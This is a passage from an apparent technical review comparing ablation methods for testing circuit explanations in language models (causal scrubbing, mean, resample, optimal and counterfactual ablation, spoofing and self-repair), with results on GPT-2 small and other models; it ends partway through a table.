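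The researchers measured the loss on web text, for predictions that follow tokens where induction is often useful. They set 100% on the scale at the original model's loss, 0.160 nats. For 0%, they resampled the outputs of the two induction heads from other text and left the rest of the model intact, which gave a loss of 0.213 nats. The scale therefore covered only 0.053 nats.

Scrubbing the values alone gave a score of 90%, the keys alone 79% and the queries alone 51%. With all three scrubbed together, the first hypothesis recovered only 35%. The researchers then let the induction heads use more information:

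| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| Adds the first-layer heads' average attention to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Keys and queries can use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Queries also allow for heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token | 86% |
| Keys also allow for exceptions around quotation marks and some common words | 89% |

Another version scored 91% by leaving several first-layer heads unscrubbed, but the researchers looked for an alternative because it made less specific claims.

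The score rises from 35% to 89% as the loss falls from 0.194 to 0.166 nats. The percentages differ so much because the baseline removes only the two heads under study. A companion experiment, on a model that checks whether parentheses balance, instead used the loss after shuffling the correct answers as its 0% point. If a baseline of that kind had given a loss of 5 nats here, the first hypothesis would have scored 99.3% and the last one 99.9%.

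One of the authors later wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew what "loss explained" means. In the same discussion, an author argued that few people adopted causal scrubbing partly because it makes explanations look bad, and that the explanations are, in their opinion, bad.

### The objections to mean ablation

When researchers say a component doesn't matter, they usually mean that its activations carry no information relevant to the task, not that deleting it would have no effect. Redwood Research bases its case for resampling on this distinction. Replacing an activation with one from a randomly chosen input removes its connection to the current input but keeps the usual properties of the component's output. Replacing it with a fixed value removes those properties too.

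The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes three ways mean ablation can mislead. First, the mean may be unlike any activation the model normally produces. For example, if the activations form a ring, their mean lies in the middle, where no activations occur.

Second, an unusual value can shift the model's output in an arbitrary direction. For example, a model that predicts numbers might give larger answers when an unimportant component is set to its mean. Ablating the component would then seem harmful on data where the model's predictions are already too high, and helpful where they are too low.

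Third, a fixed value can trigger a backup. The appendix describes a model that normally uses components M1 and M2 but learned in training to use M3 whenever M2 is switched off. If M2's mean is zero, mean ablation looks the same as switching M2 off, so M3 takes over, performance holds up, and M2 seems irrelevant. With resampling, M2 still appears to be running but has the wrong information, so performance falls, which shows that the model relies on M2.

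Resampling can also take the whole model outside its normal range. The component really does produce each replacement activation, but mixing it with activations from the current input can create a combination that never arose in training. Li and Janson point out that such conflicting information can make later activations incoherent. Redwood's argument is therefore stronger for single activations than for the model's overall state.

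### The defence in the weight-sparse transformer paper

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, gives the most detailed defence of mean ablation. The team trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero. The researchers tested the models on 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether a single or double quotation mark should close a string.

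For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes (very small parts of the model, such as single neurons) that could reach a loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The algorithm fixed all the nodes outside this set at their means over the training text. The main result is the size of the circuit at a given loss, so the researchers didn't need to choose a baseline for 0%. The ablation still affects how hard the target loss is to reach.

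Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 connections. Ablating the circuits while leaving the rest of the model intact severely reduced performance on the tasks.

They concede that their test is weaker than causal scrubbing. Scrubbing would require a circuit to work when each supposedly irrelevant node takes any value it has on the training text, and in early experiments this requirement alone was much harder to meet than mean ablation. They call mean ablation "strictly weaker", but a circuit can pass under resampling and fail under mean ablation, as in the example of an activation that is always −1 or 1. Scrubbing would also require values with the same supposed meaning to be interchangeable, and their circuits met this requirement only on some tasks. They think full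 confidence in a circuit will eventually require some form of causal scrubbing.

They defend mean ablation by arguing that its errors should mostly make a circuit look worse. An abnormal value in an irrelevant node matters only if the circuit depends on that node, and then it should harm performance much more often than help. Unpredictable effects should also do this on average. They take the loss of variation more seriously, so they also ablated the circuit itself to check that performance collapsed.

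That check makes a mistake less likely, as the researchers say, but it would not catch the one in Redwood's example. Suppose someone proposes M1 and M3 as the circuit. The circuit works when M2 is fixed at its mean, because M3 takes over. The model also fails when M1 and M3 are ablated, because it needs M1, so the wrong circuit passes both tests.

The researchers also argue that mean ablation finds more complete circuits than activation patching, by which they mean replacing activations with those from the other prompt in a matched pair. In one task, the model must remember whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching preserves the name everywhere, and a circuit can omit the nodes that copy it. Averaging over all the training text removes the name, so the circuit has to include those nodes.

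Resampling from random training text was harder than mean ablation because it supplies wrong information about everything, while resampling from a matched prompt was easier because it changes only the answer. In these experiments, the choice of reference inputs mattered more than whether the replacement values were an average or a single sample.

Some of the evidence for the circuits does not depend on ablation. One circuit appeared to measure how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. If so, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The researchers tested the unablated model on such lists, and it made that mistake.

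The defence is weakest where an algorithm chooses the circuit. Even if abnormal values usually do harm, a search for the smallest circuit with a low loss will favour the exceptions. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a 2026 replication from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested this with a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version, which used "he" and "she". In other circuits, some nodes responded to different things than they did in the full model.

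The replication mostly used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, so its results do not directly refute the defence of mean ablation. Its author suspects that mean ablation would have given more faithful circuits, but that these would have needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. A commenter on the replication had seen similar problems with both zero and mean ablation, and attributed them to searches that ablate important nodes whose effects happen to cancel out. The commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit to ablate, so that the circuit has to work whether or not they are ablated. The adversary has to make one choice for a whole batch of inputs, since otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

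## The case for optimal ablation

Zero, mean and resample ablation all replace an activation with a value chosen without regard to its effect on the model. If the loss then rises, part of the rise may come from the missing information and part from an unsuitable replacement. To try to separate the two, Li and Janson start by asking how well the model could possibly have performed on a task without the component.

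They measure performance by the KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original model's, averaged over the task's inputs, and call this average after an ablation the ablation loss gap, Δ. The original model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gap can't be negative. This avoids the problem at the last attention layer of Gemma-7B, where mean ablation improved the loss on the true next tokens. It also gives a circuit no credit for outperforming the full model by leaving out components that make its predictions worse.

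### Total ablation and the best constant

Li and Janson consider a model to be running "without this component" only if the value that replaces the component's output gives the rest of the model no information about the current input. They call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the input, and partial if it isn't. Zero, mean and resample ablation are total. Counterfactual ablation is partial because the replacement comes from a prompt matched to the current one. Adding random noise to an activation is also partial because some of the original signal remains.

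Write M(x) for the model's normal output on input x, and M(x, a) for its output when the component's activation is set to a and everything else is left alone. The average loss with the constant a is

g(a) = E[L(M(X, a), M(X))],

where X is a random input from the task and L is the KL divergence. Optimal ablation uses the constant a* that makes g(a) as small as possible.

No total ablation can have a smaller gap. A total ablation draws its replacement A from some distribution without regard to the input, so its gap is the average of g(A) over that distribution. Every value of g(A) is at least g(a*), so the average is too:

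Δ_total = E[g(A)] ≥ g(a*) = Δ_opt.

The proof fails for partial ablations, in which the replacement depends on the input. Each value of A then occurs only with certain inputs, and the loss on those inputs can be lower than g(A), so a partial ablation can do less damage than the best constant.

In the example where the activation is always −1 or 1 and later layers use only its absolute value, the best constant is either −1 or 1. The gap is then zero, as it should be, because the activation carries no information that the model uses. There is no formula for a* in real networks, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent.

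### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two effects, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that later layers needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which can contradict what the other components convey or make the model treat the input as a different one.

The model in the earlier example uses one component to distinguish two inputs and gives the right answer a probability of 99%. Measured by KL divergence, losing the component's information does 0.64 nats of damage and resampling does 2.25. Deletion therefore accounts for 0.64 of the 2.25 nats, and spoofing for the other 1.61.

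All total ablations delete everything the component conveyed about the input, so if one does more damage than another, the extra damage can't come from deletion. Li and Janson therefore attribute the whole excess over the optimal gap, Δ − Δ_opt, to spoofing.

The optimal gap may still contain some spoofing. Suppose a neuron indicates one of three answers by being low, medium or high. A medium value would push the model toward the middle answer rather than leave it undecided, so there may be no neutral value. Li and Janson acknowledge that a component may convey information so exact that no constant can represent uncertainty about the input.

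The constant can also carry information about the task as a whole. If 80% of the answers in a task were "yes", gradient descent could find a constant that pushed the model towards "yes" on every input. An optimal ablation baseline therefore represents a model whose outputs may reflect the general pattern of the answers, but which gets no information from the component about the particular input.

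### Results for single components

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task. They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers separately.

| Ablation | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
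| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

If the excess is all spoofing, then spoofing accounts for about two-thirds of the median component's gap under mean ablation and almost nine-tenths under zero ablation. Both methods would then mostly measure how poorly the replacement value suits the model.

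The rank correlations measure how closely each method's ranking of components by importance matches the ranking from counterfactual ablation. Optimal ablation has the highest correlation. Li and Janson count this in its favour because they consider counterfactual ablation the best of the earlier methods where good prompt pairs exist.

The agreement is weaker for the components with the largest effects, which researchers would be most likely to study. For the median component, the optimal gap is 88.9% of the counterfactual gap, but the average optimal gap is about 12% of the average counterfactual gap. Some components with large counterfactual gaps must therefore have much smaller optimal gaps.

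### The effect on percentage scores

When optimal ablation supplies the 0% point, its smaller gap makes scores harsher. With the median ratios above, a score of 90% would change as follows:

| Original baseline | Original score | Score against optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90% | 70% |
| Resample | 90% | 44% |
| Zero | 90% | 10% |

These ratios come from heads and MLP layers on one narrow task, so the change could be quite different for an SAE tested on ordinary text.

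A harsher score isn't automatically better, but only with optal ablation can an explanation that outputs the same vector on every input never score above 0%, because no constant does better than a*. In the example where only the activation's size matters, an explanation that always outputs 1 would score 100% against mean ablation, despite conveying nothing about the input. With optimal ablation, its score is undefined because there is no lost performance to recover.

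Small gaps also make scores unstable. If the gap is 0.0035, the average in Li and Janson's experiment, an explanation that adds 0.0035 to the loss scores 0%, and one that adds twice as much scores −100%. A small error in fitting the constant could change the score substantially. Gradient descent may miss the best constant, which would make the measured gap too large and the score too high.

### Circuits with fitted constants

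Li and Janson also used optimal ablation to test circuits. They represented GPT-2 small as a graph with 32,491 connections and replaced the value carried by each excluded connection with a constant. The best constants depend on which connections are excluded, and fitting them separately for every candidate circuit would take too long. Li and Janson therefore developed uniform gradient sampling, a search method that adjusts the constants and the choice of connections together. It randomly keeps, removes or partly removes connections, and uses the effect on the loss to update the probability that each one belongs in the circuit.

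The search method is useful even without optimal ablation. With counterfactual ablation, it found an indirect-object circuit of 385 connections with a loss of 0.220. This circuit had 52% fewer connections than the smallest one that ACDC, an earlier algorithm that tries removing connections one at a time, found with a similar loss.

Li and Janson then ran the new search with each ablation method. For circuits of 1,000 connections, about 3% of the total, optimal ablation gave a loss 32% lower than counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than resampling. Optimal ablation also gave the lowest losses on prompts such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", which the model should complete with a later year.

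Optimal ablation has a lower loss than mean or resample ablation largely by design. The proof doesn't guarantee this result here, because Li and Janson used one constant per component at all token positions, while mean ablation had a separate value for each position. The comparison with counterfactual ablation is more informative. Counterfactual ablation deletes no more information than optimal ablation, so if deletion were its only effect, its loss should be no higher. Li and Janson infer from its higher loss that it also causes a good deal of spoofing.

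Circuits that researchers had worked out by hand also fared better under optimal ablation. With optimal ablation, the search found circuits of the same size that improved on the hand-made circuit's loss by only 29% on the indirect-object task and 42% on the year task. With the other methods, it found smaller circuits that improved on it by 84–85% and 70–84%. Li and Janson argue that careful analysis probably found the important components, so a measure is suspect if random-looking alternatives do far better on it. This argument assumes that the hand-made circuits are nearly right, but Wang and colleagues' own tests showed that theirs was incomplete.

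### Whether the constants do the task themselves

Fitting constants to the task might turn unrelated components into a working circuit, much as further training would. With one constant per component, GPT-2 small has about 19,000 adjustable numbers. That is far fewer than its 124 million weights, but the indirect-object task is simple, so they might be enough.

Li and Janson tested this by fitting constants to random circuits. The indirect-object circuits had 400 to 500 connections and the year circuits had 200 to 300. In the last column below, 0% is the random circuits' average loss and 100% is the full model's loss.

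| Task and ablation | Loss of random circuits | Loss of circuit found by search | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, mean | 4.529 | 0.264 | 94.2% |
| Indirect object, resample | 6.527 | 1.779 | 72.7% |
| Indirect object, counterfactual | 4.264 | 0.191 | 95.5% |
| Indirect object, optimal | 2.723 | 0.176 | 93.5% |
| Year, mean | 1.010 | 0.033 | 96.7% |
| Year, resample | 2.109 | 0.056 | 97.3% |
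| Year, counterfactual | 1.785 | 0.021 | 98.8% |
| Year, optimal | 0.900 | 0.029 | 96.8% |

Fitted constants helped the random circuits but didn't come close to making them work. The constants were trained for only 200 batches here, compared with 10,000 in the main experiments, but a smaller check suggested that the random circuits wouldn't improve much with more training. On the indirect-object task, optimal ablation gives the lowest loss of the four methods but a lower percentage than mean or counterfactual ablation, because it also lowers the loss of the random circuits.

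Comparing against random circuits is a weak test, though, because the main search chooses the connections and the constants together, which gives it far more freedom than fitting constants to randomly chosen connections. A stronger test would run the full search on a nonsense task, like the one that exposed problems in weight-sparse circuits. If the search found a small circuit there, the constants could be helping to build mechanisms that the model doesn't have.

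They could also activate mechanisms that the model has but doesn't normally use. Li and Janson acknowledge this, but think a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because they would waste capacity. The backup heads in GPT-2 small show that the model has at least some redundancy on the indirect-object task. A newly activated mechanism makes a circuit look better than it is when optimal ablation is the test, but narrows the gap and lowers the score when optimal ablation is the baseline.

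Li and Janson also propose an extension that tests whether a component sorts inputs into k classes. It fits k constants instead of one and uses whichever gives the lowest loss on each input. If the loss stays low, the component may need to convey only the class. But choosing the best constant for each input requires knowing the correct answer. On a task with two possible answers, one constant might always produce the first answer and another the second. The model would then appear to do the task perfectly, whatever the component computes.

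Another way to remove spoofing is to train the model with dropout, which switches off random components during training so that the model learns to treat zero as a sign of missing information. Li and Janson prefer not to alter the model, because dropout changes the network that researchers want to explain and encourages redundancy among components, which makes each one look less important.

### Comparison with partial ablation

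Li and Janson describe simple experiments that have no suitable prompt pairs for counterfactual ablation. Changing "Paris is a city" to "Paris is not a city" moves every later word by one position, so the replacement activations come from the wrong words. Reversing the order of two directions, or misspelling a word so that it splits into more tokens, causes the same problem. Optimal ablation uses a single fitted constant that can replace the activation at any position, so it should suit ordinary text better than counterfactual ablation.

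The difference between partial and total ablation also affects studies of where models store facts. In causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, researchers corrupt the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". They then restore one part of the model to its normal activation and measure how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returns. The original method corrupts the subject with random noise. Li and Janson replaced the noise with a constant fitted to give the best performance after the restoration.

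In GPT-2 XL, the right answer had an average probability of 30.6% normally, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. The restored components' scores also differed more with the constant. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant.

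Using the constant instead of noise also changed a conclusion about MLP layers. With noise, restoring five of these layers at only the subject's last token recovered 19.3%, more than half of the 33.8% recovered by restoring them at all the subject's tokens. With the constant, the figures were 11.1% and 35.2%, so the last token appeared much less important.

*MIB*, an independent comparison, was less favourable. It used different ablation methods to find circuits and scored each circuit by its integrated distance from the full model, where lower is better. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, circuits found with optimal ablation scored 0.30, about the same as the 0.29 for mean ablation and far worse than the 0.03 for counterfactual ablation. However, the benchmark evaluated all the circuits with counterfactual ablation, which favours circuits found that way. It also fitted the constants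 separately from the circuit, whereas Li and Janson's search fits them together. The result is good evidence that optimal constants don't improve every search method, but little evidence about whether they make a better baseline.

The benchmark's researchers also prefer replacement values that the model would actually produce, and consider optimal ablation too slow for larger models. Li and Janson's search on GPT-2 small took one to two hours on a single A100 GPU, about as long as ACDC. Evaluating a finished circuit took another 10,000 batches of training. A baseline for one SAE site would need only one fitted vector, but researchers would have to fit a new one for each site and each body of text.

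Pochinkov (2024) proposes replacing an activation with its most common value, a constant that takes less compute to find because it requires no gradient descent. In the example of an activation that is always −1 or 1, this "peak ablation" would do no damage, while mean ablation would. However, peak ablation is not guaranteed to minimise the loss in general.

Later studies often mention optimal ablation without using it. The 2025 survey *Unboxing the Black Box* describes it alongside zero and mean ablation and calls it novel. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* cites optimal ablation and calls zero an arbitrary value, but uses zero and mean ablation.

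*Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses counterfactual ablation throughout. Two of its circuits for a task involving docstrings, the descriptions attached to computer functions, have zero accuracy under mean ablation, while one in another model keeps 92%. Optimal ablation could help explain such failures. If a circuit worked with fitted constants, the mean was a harmful replacement, but if it still failed, it probably lacked information it needed.

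### Objections to using a single constant

Even the best constant changes the signal by different amounts on different prompts. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure this with pairs of true and false statements. They assign a dose of +1 to a component's normal activation, −1 to its activation on the opposite statement and 0 to the midpoint. If a is the normal activation, a′ the activation on the opposite statement and v the replacement, the dose is

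λ = (a + a′ − 2v)/(a′ − a).

Suppose the activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Replacing the 4 with a constant 3 gives a dose of 0, which removes the distinction between true and false. If the activations for another pair are 5 and 3, replacing the 5 with the same constant gives a dose of −1, so the component indicates the opposite answer. Ahmad and colleagues make this point about zero, mean and resample ablation, but it also applies to a fitted constant.

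They therefore vary the dose and measure how later parts of the model respond. Across four chat models, the responses of 68 of the 81 later directions they tested were reliably related to the dose, and straight lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at two other doses well. An experiment with only one replacement value can't distinguish a gradual response from a sudden switch. Optimal ablation minimises average damage, but it doesn't show how the damage grows as the signal weakens.

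*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which presents a method for splitting a network's weights into simpler parts, sets a stricter standard for calling parts unimportant. The network's output should stay the same whether researchers remove all the unimportant parts, only some of them, or a fraction of each. Optimal ablation requires only one constant that does no harm. The two standards give different results for the activation that is always −1 or 1. Optimal ablation gives it no importance because fixing it at 1 does no harm. The stricter standard would count it as important because halving it changes the size that later layers depend on, even though the activation conveys nothing about the input.

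## Whether the ablation method changes the verdict on a circuit

When two ablation methods give the same circuit different scores, the cause may be measurement error, meaning that the circuit has some true degree of faithfulness and at least one method measures it badly. Li and Janson largely take this view in their account of spoofing, where they attribute the extra damage from zero, mean and resample ablation to a fault in the replacement value. Alternatively, the methods may measure different things. Each removes some information and leaves the rest in place, so a circuit has to compute less under some methods than under others.

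If ablation methods give different results because some are inaccurate, researchers should find the most accurate method and use it everywhere. But if the methods measure different things, no method is best in general, and a score means little until researchers say which ablation produced it and why they chose it.

### Retesting the indirect-object circuit

Miller and colleagues retested the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which had kept 87% of the model's logit difference in the original test. The two names can appear in either order in each of the task's sentence templates. For example, the repeated name comes first in "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", but second if the sentence begins "When Mary and John".

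The original test ablated nodes, meaning whole attention heads. Researchers can instead ablate edges, the connections from one component to a later one. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. Miller and colleagues varied this choice and several others:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
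| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more sentences for mean ablation | Higher |
| Average the percentages for each prompt, instead of dividing the averages | Substantially higher |
| Use prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |

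Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections, or edges, at particular token positions, so ablating all other edges at those positions is the test closest to their claim. The median score on that test was well over 100%, so the model favoured the right name more strongly with the other edges ablated than with them intact. Miller and colleagues argue that scores above 100% or below 0% would have given Wang and colleagues much less confidence in the circuit, and might have led them to include different edges.

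Resampling had a statistically clear effect in node ablation but not in edge ablation. The size of one methodological choice's effect can therefore depend on another choice.

The order of averaging and dividing matters because the full model's logit difference is very small on some prompts. Suppose it is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The second method gives both prompts equal weight, even though the model barely prefers one name over the other on the second prompt.

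Small denominators can also produce absurd scores for single prompts. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit recovers 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found several prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. Because the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

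### Two other circuits

Miller and colleagues also retested a circuit that completes docstrings in a small model with four attention layers and no MLPs. The model reads a Python function and has to name the next parameter in the function's description. The original study replaced whole heads with their values on other prompts and ignored token positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit did much better with mean ablation than with resampling. The original researchers might therefore have trusted their circuit more or less depending on which test they had run.

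The choice of token positions also had a large effect on the score. The docstring circuit scored poorly when Miller and colleagues kept its heads active only at the positions the original study had listed. This suggests that the heads also matter at other positions, which the original test could not have shown.

Their third example is a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When the whole model was mean-ablated, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing among three sports. When the whole model was ablated by resampling, accuracy was 0%, because the replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport and so pointed to a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling. This does not contradict the original researchers' claim, because they had only wanted to find where the model recalls the sport.

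Using these two accuracies as baselines would also produce very different scores. Suppose the full model is always right and an explanation is 33% accurate, which is no better than guessing. The explanation scores 0% against the mean-ablated model and 33% against the resampled one. The second score is higher because resampling gives the model a wrong answer, which makes it less accurate than guessing.

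### The compiled model with two correct circuits

Nobody knows the right circuit in a trained network, so when methods disagree, one of them could always be wrong. The compiled X-Proportion model avoids this problem because its algorithm is known. It outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. Given y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

The model performs the task using one MLP layer and one later attention head. The head receives the input both directly and through the MLP. The head uses only each token's position from the direct connection, so the information about which characters are x must come through the MLP.

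The circuit needs the direct connection only under zero ablation, because zeroing the connection removes positional information that resampling preserves. By the same reasoning, mean ablation would agree with resampling if researchers averaged at each position separately, but with zero ablation if they averaged over all positions together.

The two results differ because one method requires the circuit to supply the positions and the other provides them, not because either result contains measurement error. Knowing the algorithm does not settle whether the circuit should have to supply them. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not by itself define a correct circuit, because the ablation partly determines the task.

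For the same reason, even a perfect search algorithm will appear to make mistakes if researchers judge it against a circuit they found with a different ablation.

### Which differences are errors

The compiled model shows that some disagreements between ablation methods arise because the methods ask different questions, but it doesn't show that all of them do. Differences caused by the number of sentences used to estimate the mean are clearly measurement error, since nobody would want a circuit whose task was to cope with a poor estimate.

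Ablating edges tests a different claim from ablating nodes, and the right choice between them is usually clear. Miller and colleagues recommend ablating edges if the circuit consists of edges, and ablating at particular token positions if the circuit specifies them. They see no such rule for choosing the replacement value, because the right value depends on whether the circuit is meant to include the computation that determines that the output is a name.

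Testing nodes when the claim is about edges can cause large errors. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studied five Pythia models' circuits for copying a token from earlier in a sequence. Keeping every connection that leaves a selected component, instead of only the selected connections, raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. But in the indirect-object circuit, the stricter edge test raised the score, so no fixed correction can convert scores from one test to the other.

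The copying study also weakens one step in Miller and colleagues' argument, their suggestion that a researcher who used another ablation might find a different circuit and therefore a different algorithm. The study's researchers extracted 75 circuits using tokens that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits had different connections but worked about equally well on each other's tokens. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

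The researchers checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests found different circuits and different behaviour for the two rules. The study varied the input tokens, not the ablation method, but it shows that two circuits with different connections can represent the same algorithm.

### Self-repair

Self-repair, also called the Hydra effect, is a change in later components that compensates for the loss of an ablated one. It complicates any ablation experiment because the ablated network may do the task differently from the way the researchers wanted to explain.

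The backup heads in GPT-2 small are the best-documented example. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measured how strongly the model favoured the right name over the other one before and after removing the three heads that normally copy the right name. This preference, measured as a logit difference, fell only 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

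The researchers then removed the main heads while holding the backups at their normal outputs, so the backups could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the change in the backups had been supporting the model's performance. The backups' contribution also grew as the researchers removed more of the main heads, so the repair is gradual.

Some self-repair comes from normalisation. A transformer rescales the residual stream before each layer, so removing one component can change the relative strength of all the others. When the researchers held this scaling fixed, the backup heads kept about 80% of the increase in their importance, so rescaling explains only a small part of the repair in these heads.

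Self-repair also limits how much a better replacement value can help. The paper gives a simple model of a backup:

output = b + [q + (1 − q)a]w.

Here q is 1 if the main component is present and 0 if it is removed, a is the backup's activation, w is the contribution to the right answer, and b is everything else. With the main component present, the output is b + w, so replacing a with zero, its mean, its value on another input or the best constant has no effect. Every ablation method would therefore make the backup look irrelevant. The backup matters only when the main component is removed, because the output is then b + aw.

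To find such backups, the researchers ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads removed. They then rank the heads by how much their effect grows:

score = (effect with the main heads removed) − (effect in the intact model).

They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well this ranking picked out the eight known backups among 141 heads. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing. They compared four replacement rules, including one that draws values from a normal distribution with the activations' mean and spread.

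| Ranking | Zero | Mean | Resample | Random normal values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating one head in the intact model | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
| Growth in effect after removing the main heads | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

Changing the replacement rule moves the single-head ranking by up to 0.15 but the growth ranking by only 0.033. Under every rule, the growth ranking does far better than the best single-head ranking. For this purpose, which heads to remove together matters more than what to replace them with.

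This is good evidence, but only about one famous circuit. The comparison of the four replacement rules covers only the indirect-object task. With zero ablation, the top eight heads in the growth ranking include only four of the eight backups. A ranking based on which heads are active together reaches an AUC of 0.93 without ablating anything. Across four mechanisms, the growth score agreed with direct measurements of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

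The effect of self-repair on a circuit test depends on which components are ablated and what values replace their activations. Ablating everything outside a circuit also disables any backups there, so the circuit has to work alone. If researchers ablate the circuit instead, those backups can compensate and make it look unnecessary. The replacement value can also determine whether a backup responds, as in Redwood Research's example of a component that takes over when another appears to be switched off.

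### Repeating the tests with mean ablation

A simple way to check a conclusion is to repeat the experiment with a different ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* did this for six tasks, including addition, logic and the indirect-object task, in five models. It mainly tested whether a task's circuit is specific to that task, by comparing the accuracy lost when that circuit was ablated with the accuracy lost when other tasks' circuits were ablated. It used two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to estimate which parts of the model matter.

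| Circuit made of | Search method | Specificity with zero ablation | Specificity with mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Attention heads and MLP layers | RelP | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Single neurons | RelP | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

The figures are the extra accuracy, in percentage points, that a task loses when researchers ablate its own circuit instead of another task's. With either ablation, circuits made of whole heads and layers are barely specific to their tasks, while circuits made of neurons are much more specific. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy losses under the two ablations were also closely correlated, at 0.97 for heads and layers and 0.86 or 0.80 for neurons, depending on the search method.

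The agreement was imperfect. The researchers also measured how much more accuracy a model lost when they removed a circuit than when they removed a random set of the same size, as a share of the model's normal accuracy. For neuron circuits found with RelP in two Llama models, this figure fell from 0.49 and 0.48 with zero ablation to 0.36 and 0.39 with mean ablation.

The choice of search method mattered more than the choice between zero and mean ablation. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined heads and layers, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

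These conclusions probably survive the change of ablation method because of the study's design. The researchers ablate a small part of the model and leave the rest intact. They also compare two sets of components ablated in the same way, so any damage that zeroing does to both largely cancels out. A test of whether a circuit works alone has neither advantage, since it ablates most of the model and compares the result with the intact model.

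*Circuit Condensation* supports this explanation. Some of its small circuits fail completely under mean ablation, and its results across circuits suggest that sensitivity to the ablation method grows as researchers ablate more connections. In models without the paper's extra training, the circuits that still work under a different ablation method generally keep most of the model's connections.

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to new languages, used mean ablation for its main experiments and repeated them with zero ablation. In one Llama model, a comparison set of heads called "Near-zero" kept the most accuracy on several languages when all other heads were zeroed. But removing those heads from the intact model did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit, so researchers using only the first test would have chosen the wrong set. The paper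 suggests that other heads can do the same work as the Near-zero heads, or that zeroing the rest removes heads that normally interfere.

### Choosing between circuits of the same size

A score that is too high or too low can still be useful if it ranks better circuits above worse ones. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores do this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* They took published circuits for four tasks and made new ones by swapping some components for others outside the circuit. Each new circuit was the same size as the original, so neither could score higher simply by containing more of the model.

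They scored each circuit by the KL divergence between its predictions and the full model's, using resample, mean or zero ablation. To decide which of two circuits was really better, they counted how often each gave the same answer as the full model on a separate set of prompts. For the year task they counted valid answers instead. The table gives the percentage of pairs of edited circuits in which the worse circuit got the better score.

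| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
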